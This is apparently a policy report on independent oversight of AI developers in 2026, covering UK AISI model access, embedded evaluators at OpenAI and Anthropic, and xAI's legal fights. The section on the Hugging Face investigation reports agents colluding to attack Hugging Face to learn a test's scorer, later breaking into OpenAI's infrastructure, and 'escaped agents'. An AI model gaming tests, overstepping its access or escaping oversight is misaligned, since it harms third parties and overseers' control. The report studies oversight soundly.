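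The British government replied, in a statement carried by Business Standard, that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country can deal with them alone. A model released in California can help someone attack a British ministry. That gives Britain a strong claim to know what the model can do, but a weaker claim to test it before release, because the Americans could share their results. A better argument for a second test is that two evaluators catch more problems than one, and that a government trying to win an AI race with China may be lenient towards its own companies. Britain also has a diplomatic interest in testing, because Burnham wants the country to be an "honest broker" on AI and AISI's expertise is much of what it has to offer.

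### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had helped ministers and technology executives to talk (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

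Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between two newspaper reports, and the restriction may have lasted longer. Narayan's announcement came 41 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, and it is unclear whether AISI got the model even then.

Britain's access to Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that anything changed, because Politico had named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that Narayan did not list every model under evaluation, and that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access, though the government was now in effect announcing its return. The American reviewers may also have finished with the models in question, in which case the policy of reviewing them first may still stand.

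When asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What an evaluator can do without early access

AISI can test a model without anyone's permission once the model is on public sale. But testing then comes too late to influence the release, and without the developer's help AISI gets only black-box access with the safeguards on. AISI also can't test a model like Mythos 5.1 this way, because only approved partners can use it.

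The AI Security Institute (AISI) can also study open-weight models, which anyone can download to examine their internal workings. When AISI tested the cyber abilities of two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So even if every American developer shut AISI out, it could still learn roughly what their models can do, about half a year late. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, De Zoete made a related argument in his letter, that AISI tests a range of models that represent jumps in ability across the industry. On that view, a test of GPT-6 Astra also gives some idea of what Mythos 5.1 can do. This is reasonable for abilities, which tend to spread from one developer to the next, but a test of GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether Anthropic's safeguards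 work.

An agreement between governments, the route Britain took in October, is quick and needs no statute, but the White House can change its mind again. Britain's best protection is to make AISI useful to the Americans. Its counterpart in Washington gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). American testers also use Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, but it is open source, so Britain could hardly withhold it in a dispute. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Britain could gain more leverage by working on open-weight models and building many more data centres, but this would take years.

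On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he also wanted the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The G20 summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long, The Straits Times reports in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The United States, whose consent matters most, may not sign, because President Trump has dismissed international guardrails.

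Burnham's Labour Party promised in its manifesto "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By December 2025 the government had not introduced a bill (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). On 4 September Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) told Byrne on 23 September, the day before Politico's story, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the end of November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

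A law could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company that refused would then be obstructing a lawful demand. The law would do little about models that developers don't sell there. If Washington responded with a conflicting order, a company would have to break one country's law to obey the other's, as can happen under China's law against foreign audit inspections. A legal duty might also lose AISI some goodwill, because companies may tell a research partner things they wouldn't tell a regulator.

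Parliament has also had to negotiate for information. In early December Anthropic declined to give Byrne's committee the full text of a report by METR on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, saying that the redacted parts could help competitors. Byrne (2026) replied on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that this justified not publishing the material but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for the full report by 11 December.

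Britain could leave the early tests to the American body. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that this body had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI by May. Relying on its results would be the cheapest option and would give the White House no reason to object to foreign access. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes doubts about whether the body can still share its findings with the public. The US government might share them with Britain in confidence, but AISI could not check them without access to the model.

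## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

A company can let an outside evaluator into its offices and still keep the evaluator from learning much, because their contract sets which records the evaluator can see, whom it can talk to and what it can publish. OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated such contracts in autumn 2026, after both publicly promised evaluators roughly the same access as their own employees.

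### From pledges to contracts

In September 2026, after that summer's incidents with escaped agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story republished by Boise State Public Radio.

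The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published its conditions in an open letter on 18 September. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), evaluators wanted the same systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors, access to its board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. They also wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities. More than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The forum's members hope to do this work themselves, so they would benefit from good terms, but most of these conditions would protect their competitors just as well.

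The private talks differed from the public pledges. On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that both companies had sought strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

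Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, which leaves open whether it described some. It said that evaluators it had already worked with had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it only redacted confidential information. Both replies may well have been accurate when the companies gave them, because one person told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already progressed by 8 October.

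A week later Anthropic gave METR much of what the letter had asked for. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with only METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier learn more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

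OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The contract with Apollo is the one with the most published detail, and it differs from METR's arrangement at Anthropic mainly in what the evaluators can reach:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company computers, office space and internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
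| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague in risk work, outside the excluded subjects | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
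| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can dispute them publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's publication terms are better than the October report suggested, but the access is well short of what Altman promised. Tomek Korbak, one of the three employees OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

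### The Hugging Face investigation

In August, before anyone had promised outside evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

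OpenAI first invited the outside evaluators for two days at the end of July. After they told the company that their data had gaps, it invited them back twice, for six days in all. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning. From these they worked out that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

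The extra visits improved the findings. The researchers had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They did not learn until the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. A report written after the planned two days would have contained that mistake, and probably others.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's handling of the affair. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents did in that period, but could not judge whether OpenAI had missed warnings or was fixing the right things.

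OpenAI could also redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to trust the researchers on this, which is better than having to trust OpenAI.

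### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer has good reasons to choose its own evaluators. Few groups have the necessary skill, and a careless one could leak secrets or let attackers in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year, though only for public models, and had later probed its systems. But the developer can also choose lenient evaluators, and those who want to be chosen again have a reason to be lenient.

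Anthropic's tiers may add to this pressure on newcomers. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterward. A probation period is reasonable, but Anthropic decides whether SecureBio passes while SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's own work.

Payment creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The evaluators' open letter objects to this kind of tie. Goodfire's independence is also open to question, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.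 According to Zvi, Goodfire turned the idea down.

METR takes no payment from OpenAI for its assessments. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face investigation, which METR valued at about $400,000, but the investigators could hardly have run their experiments without it. Donations can replace fees, at least for the best-known groups. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic money too unpredictable to support the whole field and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common assessment fund. This would stop an evaluator's income from depending on one client's goodwill. The fund would work best if someone other than the companies assigned the evaluators, because otherwise each company could still pick the one it liked.

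Even with money from donations or a common fund, evaluators would still depend on the companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Which records, which people and how much time

Companies limit the scope of an audit to protect secrets and because a narrow question is easier to answer. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests and can't publish results about models used only internally. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work closer to consulting than auditing.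 As Zvi points out, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

According to The Decoder, METR wants a thorough investigation of an incident to include more than interviews and transcripts. Investigators should also be able to run every model involved, search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, have parts of that data removed to see whether the behaviour changes. Removing data is expensive, and a company could fairly refuse to do it for a minor incident. The other requests mostly require staff time and some loss of secrecy.

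Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture is harder to judge. Architecture is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and METR can test most behaviour without it. But a new design could, for example, let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that nobody can read, which an evaluator ought to know about. Anthropic could let one member of the team see the design and report only whether it affects the risks.

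Limits on talking to staff are probably the most damaging of OpenAI's terms. Employees know which records exist, so an evaluator who can't speak to them freely may not know what to ask for. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find these blind spots: "They tell you what you're missing."

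Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. The rule is sensible because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which makes it awkward for the company to refuse often. But the rule doesn't help with things that employees never mention. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. CNBC reports that Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed employees, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If Balesni is right, few employees on an approved list of interviewees will speak frankly.

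On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The interviews would not be private if the observers that the companies had discussed sat in on them. A company could reasonably have an observer present when evaluators handle model weights, but not during interviews.

The other proposed safeguard, a ban on working at two companies at once, would protect secrets but would soon use up the small supply of competent evaluators. The ban doesn't seem to have been kept in full, at least for organisations, because METR signed with OpenAI a month after it started working inside Anthropic. Separate teams for each company would also protect secrets and would put less strain on that supply.

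Short assessments can still be useful. One employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. It also quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, who later described the output of such agents as often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Giving evaluators a right to extend the work when they find gaps in the data, as OpenAI allowed in August, would help more than a longer fixed term.

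### Who decides on redactions

Some redactions are justified because details of a successful attack can help other attackers, and training details can help competitors. But the company also benefits from removing embarrassing evidence, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind a redaction.

The rules have improved since June, when METR (2026) noted above its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. A communications department has no special knowledge of trade secrets, so requiring its approval suggests a concern with reputation as well as confidentiality. Under Anthropic's October terms, METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

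METR had already tried something like this in March. Anthropic gave it the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. This is a useful check, but METR could only complain about a redaction and had no power to restore the passage.

A neutral referee could settle disputes between a company and an evaluator over what the evaluator may publish. Both sides would agree in advance on someone with technical knowledge, no stake in either organisation and a duty of secrecy. The referee would read the disputed passage and decide within a few days whether to publish it, paraphrase it or leave it out. Companies might resist letting an outsider make the final decision about their secrets, but they could limit the referee's power to passages that the evaluator considers important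 to its conclusions. A referee might also have helped in the December dispute over METR's report on Anthropic's research by deciding whether a parliamentary committee could read the redacted parts in confidence.

A referee cannot restore material that an evaluator chose to leave out of a report. Wijk and colleagues admit that, even though OpenAI was not paying them, they were conscious while drafting and redacting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stand by their conclusions and, to their credit, disclosed the pressure.

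### Who can end the arrangement

A developer must be able to remove an evaluator who leaks secrets or breaks security rules, but it can then also remove one who finds too much, or not renew the contract. In a comment beneath METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers several companies, a reader points to a footnote where METR acknowledges that any of them could have left the process silently at any time. METR also writes that it tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. If the most worrying company can drop out unnoticed, readers can't tell how representative the results are.

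Some evidence suggests that evaluators don't always lose access when they criticize a company. In May METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator had. This is encouraging, but Anthropic was under public pressure by then, and people would notice if a company dropped an evaluator as well known as METR. Smaller evaluators have less protection. A contract could require both sides to announce an early termination and let the evaluator publish what it has found so far.

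### What a legal duty would change

The one-page White House accord of 29 September is the closest thing the leading American companies have to a common commitment on outside audits. It includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but, Reuters notes, doesn't explain how to conduct the reviews. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court could enforce it.

In its November announcement, OpenAI wrote that the new assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi thinks this is plausibly true. A company can apparently satisfy the accord while choosing its own assessors, agreeing to the questions they examine, and deciding how long the assessments last.

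A law requiring audits could set in advance most of the terms that evaluators now negotiate one by one. It could list the records an auditor must see, protect employees who speak to the auditor, and require a company to explain publicly why an auditor left. It could also set rules on conflicts of interest, as the EU has done for the experts the Commission appoints.

But a law that only required companies to hire an auditor would change much less. The company would still choose and pay the auditor, and could comply by allowing a few weeks of black-box tests. A law also can't make evaluation methods reliable. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less consistent as an evaluation widens from a single model to many agents working together, and called the situation "a mess". A detailed law might therefore lock in tests that soon become obsolete.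 Legislators would be safer setting out the auditor's rights of access and publication in law, and leaving the methods to a body that can revise them.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Like those examiners, METR's six researchers have desks and computers inside Anthropic. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, because they work for the regulator. To give AI evaluators the same position, a government would have to employ them itself or give a private body legal powers. Either way, it would have to compete with the AI companies for the few people who can do the work.

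## X and xAI against French prosecutors and a Californian disclosure law

OpenAI and Anthropic could bargain with their evaluators because no law forced them to accept any. X and xAI had less freedom because they faced legal demands. X is a social media platform, and xAI develops Grok, a chatbot available on X. Both now belong to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. French prosecutors demanded X's recommendation algorithm (the software that decides which posts each user sees), and X refused. A Californian law required xAI to publish a summary of its training data, and xAI sued.

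### The request for X's algorithm

Paris prosecutors opened an investigation in January 2025 after two complaints about bias in X's algorithm, one from the French lawmaker Eric Bothorel. In early July they handed the case to the police, who could then search premises, tap phones and summon X's managers. On 19 July the prosecutors sent X a judicial request for access to the algorithm. X said within days that it would not cooperate, according to ThePrint's *X says it won't cooperate with 'politically motivated' French probe*.

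X accused the prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech, and said it had a "legal right" to refuse. It is unclear which right it meant. X also objected that the prosecutors were treating the case as organised crime, which could allow the police to tap employees' personal devices.

X said the prosecutors wanted real-time data as well as the algorithm. The prosecutor's office said it had asked only for the algorithm, and had offered a secure channel so that investigators could examine it in confidence. X would have had a better reason to withhold real-time data, which can reveal what individual users are doing, but that doesn't explain why it withheld the algorithm too.

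X's most specific objection was to the experts. It said the prosecutors wanted two researchers, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, to analyse the data, and accused both of "open hostility towards X". A company can fairly ask for impartial experts, and the obvious remedy is to choose different ones, but X used the objection as a reason to give the data to nobody. Panahi denied any part in the investigation, but X stood by its statement. Panahi said that someone had mentioned his name by mistake because he had worked with Chavalarias, and that he would sue for defamation if he received hate speech.

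Other researchers may now hesitate to advise prosecutors on a case against X. An authority can reduce that risk by keeping objections to experts confidential and letting the experts continue their work while it considers them.

### What investigators could do without X

The prosecutors had several ways to continue without X's cooperation:

| Date | Step | What it let investigators do without the company's help |
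|---|---|---|
| Early July 2025 | The police take over the case | Search, tap phones, watch suspects and summon them |
| 19 July 2025 | Prosecutors request the algorithm | Nothing, because X had to supply it |
| February 2026 | Police search X's Paris office | Look for evidence on the premises |
| April 2026 | Musk misses a voluntary interview | Continue without his account |
| May 2026 | Investigating judges take over | Use a warrant to place absent suspects under formal investigation |

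After X's refusal, prosecutors also widened the investigation to cover suspected complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children, and suspected denial of crimes against humanity, which is an offence in France. Grok had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for disinfection, although it later posted a correction. In January 2026 prosecutors added the sexual deepfakes that Grok had made of real people without their consent.

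Investigators could gather much of the evidence for these newer allegations from outside. Grok's posts were public. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026) says X replaced a child-protection tool called SAFER with its own system in 2025. Between June and October that year, the number of France-related reports that X sent to the American clearing house for child abuse material fell by 81.4%. The fall is a good reason to ask whether X was missing more abuse, though it doesn't prove that it was.

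Journalists could also test Grok without X's permission. In January 2026 X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Weeks later, CBS News tested Grok and found that it still made such edits for users in the United States, Britain and the EU. When CBS News asked xAI about this, it received the reply "Legacy media lies," which appeared to be automatic.

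This kind of black-box test works well when the harm is visible in the output, but it is much less useful for investigating the original complaint, that X had biased its recommendations. Researchers can compare what different accounts see, but without access to the algorithm or someone who can explain it, they would struggle to distinguish deliberate bias from the effects of users' own behaviour.

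Police searched X's Paris office in early February with help from the European policing agency Europol, according to CBS News' *X office in France searched as Paris prosecutor summons Elon Musk*. A search only finds what is in the building, and a local office may not hold the algorithm. The European Commission has no power to search the offices of developers of general-purpose models.

On the day of the search, the prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Neither attended. Under French rules they could have stayed silent or left at any time, and the investigation didn't depend on their testimony. Legal experts cited by Reuters thought it wiser to give a reason for refusing, so that the refusal wouldn't look like obstruction.

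The French prosecutors also needed American help, because X's parent company and most senior managers are in the United States. In March they suggested to the US Justice Department and the financial regulator that someone might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI, according to WTOP News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026). The US government reportedly refused to assist the French investigation. If so, French investigators have little chance of questioning people or obtaining computer records in the US against the company's will.

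In early May the prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. Normally the judges would summon them first. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that if they fail to appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same legal effect. Failing to appear therefore no longer delays the case, though it still denies the judges a chance to ask questions. It is unclear whether the judges have since granted the request. Musk has denied the initial accusations and called the investigation politically motivated.

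X publicly contested the French demand, but it also withheld evidence by refusing to hand over its algorithm. Ignoring a judicial request can lead to a fine or a charge of obstructing justice, yet none of the seven suspected offences that Reuters listed in April concerned this refusal. The investigators complained more directly about other cases, in which they said X had hampered their inquiries by failing to supply basic information about subscribers suspected of hate speech and antisemitism. Missing a voluntary interview is not obstruction, but withholding this information would be if X did so on purpose. X could also have been slow or disorganised.

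### The EU fine over researchers' access

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Part of the fine was for failing to give outside researchers access to public data, because X had banned scraping (automated collection of posts) and put up needless barriers, according to Liberal.gr's *Έφεση ασκεί το Χ κατά του προστίμου των 120 εκατ. ευρώ*. The rest of the fine was for X's misleading blue check marks and its incomplete database of advertisements.

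Researchers can use public data to study a platform without seeing its code or entering its offices. A platform can limit this oversight just by changing its terms of use to ban scraping. The Commission responded slowly, fining X only after a two-year investigation.

X contested its 120-million-euro EU fine through an ordinary appeal to the EU's General Court in February 2026. It alleged "grave procedural errors" and breaches of its rights of defence, according to TAG24's *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations*.

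In September the US Justice Department asked to join the case on X's side. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) notes that this was the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months, after it moved in July to intervene in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre. The Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine in court. A government may properly support a company's legal arguments, but its involvement also makes enforcement politically harder, because the Commission now has to consider its relations with Washington as well as its case against X.

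### What AB 2013 makes developers publish

California's AB 2013 requires far less than the French prosecutors asked for. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data before they make a system available to Californians. The law also covers systems released since the start of 2022.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that developers must cover under the Californian law. A developer must name the sources or owners of its datasets, describe the kinds of data and how they serve the system's purpose, and give the number of data points, as a range if necessary. It must also disclose whether it bought or licensed the data and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. The remaining topics are data cleaning, the dates when the data were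 collected and first used, and synthetic (computer-generated) data.

The law lets developers keep the datasets themselves secret, along with their source code and model weights, so an illustrator can't look up whether Grok trained on a particular drawing. It also exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defence. It has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition.

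AB 2013 doesn't require anyone to check the summaries. OpenAI, which hasn't sued, describes its training data in broad groups such as public material and data from partnerships and users. A regulator would learn little from such a summary about how safe a model is.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited disclosure of its own the next day. It argued that full compliance would require more detail and would expose its trade secrets. California replied that xAI had no standing to sue, meaning that the law had not harmed or threatened it. The court disagreed, because xAI clearly didn't want to disclose any more and the state had not ruled out enforcement, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

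xAI contested the law openly. It went to court before the law took effect and told the judge that it might not be complying in full. But a lawsuit doesn't suspend a law. Since the court refused to block AB 2013, xAI has had no permission to leave out anything the law requires. If its summary falls short, it is breaking the law while it appeals, and the state could take action.

### The compelled-speech argument

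The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects both the right to speak and the right to stay silent. xAI argues that California violates its right to stay silent by forcing it to describe how it builds Grok. *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (Murphy, Xi and colleagues, 2026), filed in a separate dispute over drug prices, sets out the company's position most fully. Its lawyers argued that the protection applies to companies and to statements of plain fact, and that the choice of training data is the "secret sauce" that sets xAI's models apart.

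American courts don't treat all compelled speech alike. As Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, they use three tests, and which one a judge picks often decides the case:

| Test | What the state has to show | Who favours it for AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass | xAI |
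| Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The trial judge, at this early stage |
| Zauderer test, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome | Groups supporting California |

California argues that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare AI systems and work out where a system's biases and limitations might come from. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief with 28 other scholars and groups, likens AB 2013 to a law requiring ingredient labels.

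On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He applied the rule that a law forcing a company to address the public directly faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He found that the required summaries probably are commercial speech, because they inform people choosing between products on the market. He did not believe xAI's claim that nobody could usefully judge a model from information about its datasets.

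xAI also claimed that California's real purpose was to root out bias in training data, which would make the law an attack on particular views. Bernal rejected this too. The language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and it appears nowhere in the law.

However, the judge did not apply Zauderer, the easiest test for California to pass, because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising and he thought AB 2013 was too far removed from that. Under intermediate scrutiny, he could not yet tell whether the law demanded more than necessary. xAI therefore had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, but an injunction requires a likelihood. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) also highlights this distinction. California kept its law, but xAI still has a realistic way to win later.

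### The trade-secret argument

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI argues that its datasets are property whose value depends on secrecy, and that publication destroys that value. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

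Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had not shown that any of its own datasets was one. It had argued in general terms that differences between companies' datasets matter, without claiming that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. It had also acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap.

A company that describes a secret precisely in a lawsuit risks revealing it, but courts can accept evidence under seal, so xAI could have given the judge more than hypotheticals. xAI made a better argument on appeal, saying that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. A competitor that learns xAI paid for a particular archive may well buy the same one. It learns almost nothing from xAI's existing disclosure that it uses public internet data.

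xAI also called the law too vague, since AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal was unconvinced, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent trouble.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and told it that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of xAI. They cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November.

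xAI has tried to weaken those precedents as well. Its brief on drug prices urged the Supreme Court to review the Ninth Circuit decision that Bernal had relied on, which upheld an Oregon law requiring drug makers to explain their prices. xAI called itself an outsider to the pharmaceutical industry but warned that the ruling had no clear limit. By the same logic, it argued, a state could make Rolex explain its prices or Coca-Cola reveal its formula.

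X won a similar case in 2024, when the Ninth Circuit blocked a Californian law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports had to address disputed political topics such as hate speech and misinformation. Training data is a less political subject, which may be why xAI has had a harder time.

The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the Ninth Circuit decides, so a final ruling on the constitutional questions may be years away.

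### What the arguments would mean for audit laws

The compelled-speech argument would do the most damage if it succeeded. California's SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish their safety frameworks and report publicly on how they assess and reduce risks, and New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. A broad ruling for xAI could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) calls such a ruling a "roadmap" for challenging other disclosure laws. Whitmer and Rashkovich filed a brief against xAI, so they have reason to stress the danger, but laws do usually fail strict scrutiny.

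Safety laws may be more vulnerable than AB 2013. A list of data sources is factual, but a risk report requires a developer to judge how dangerous its own product is. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a Californian law that made online services report on risks to children, because it required companies "to opine on" harmful content. California could therefore win against xAI by arguing that AB 2013 requires only facts, and still struggle to defend SB 53. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts about a product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed subject.

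xAI's own reasoning would reach into the records that auditors most want to see. Murphy and colleagues include among the things a company may keep to itself what its internal analysis shows about a product's flaws. For an AI developer, that would cover the results of dangerous-capability tests. They concede in a footnote that health and safety warnings may deserve the most lenient test, which gives a state some room to require warnings about serious dangers. But a warning is much shorter than an audit report.

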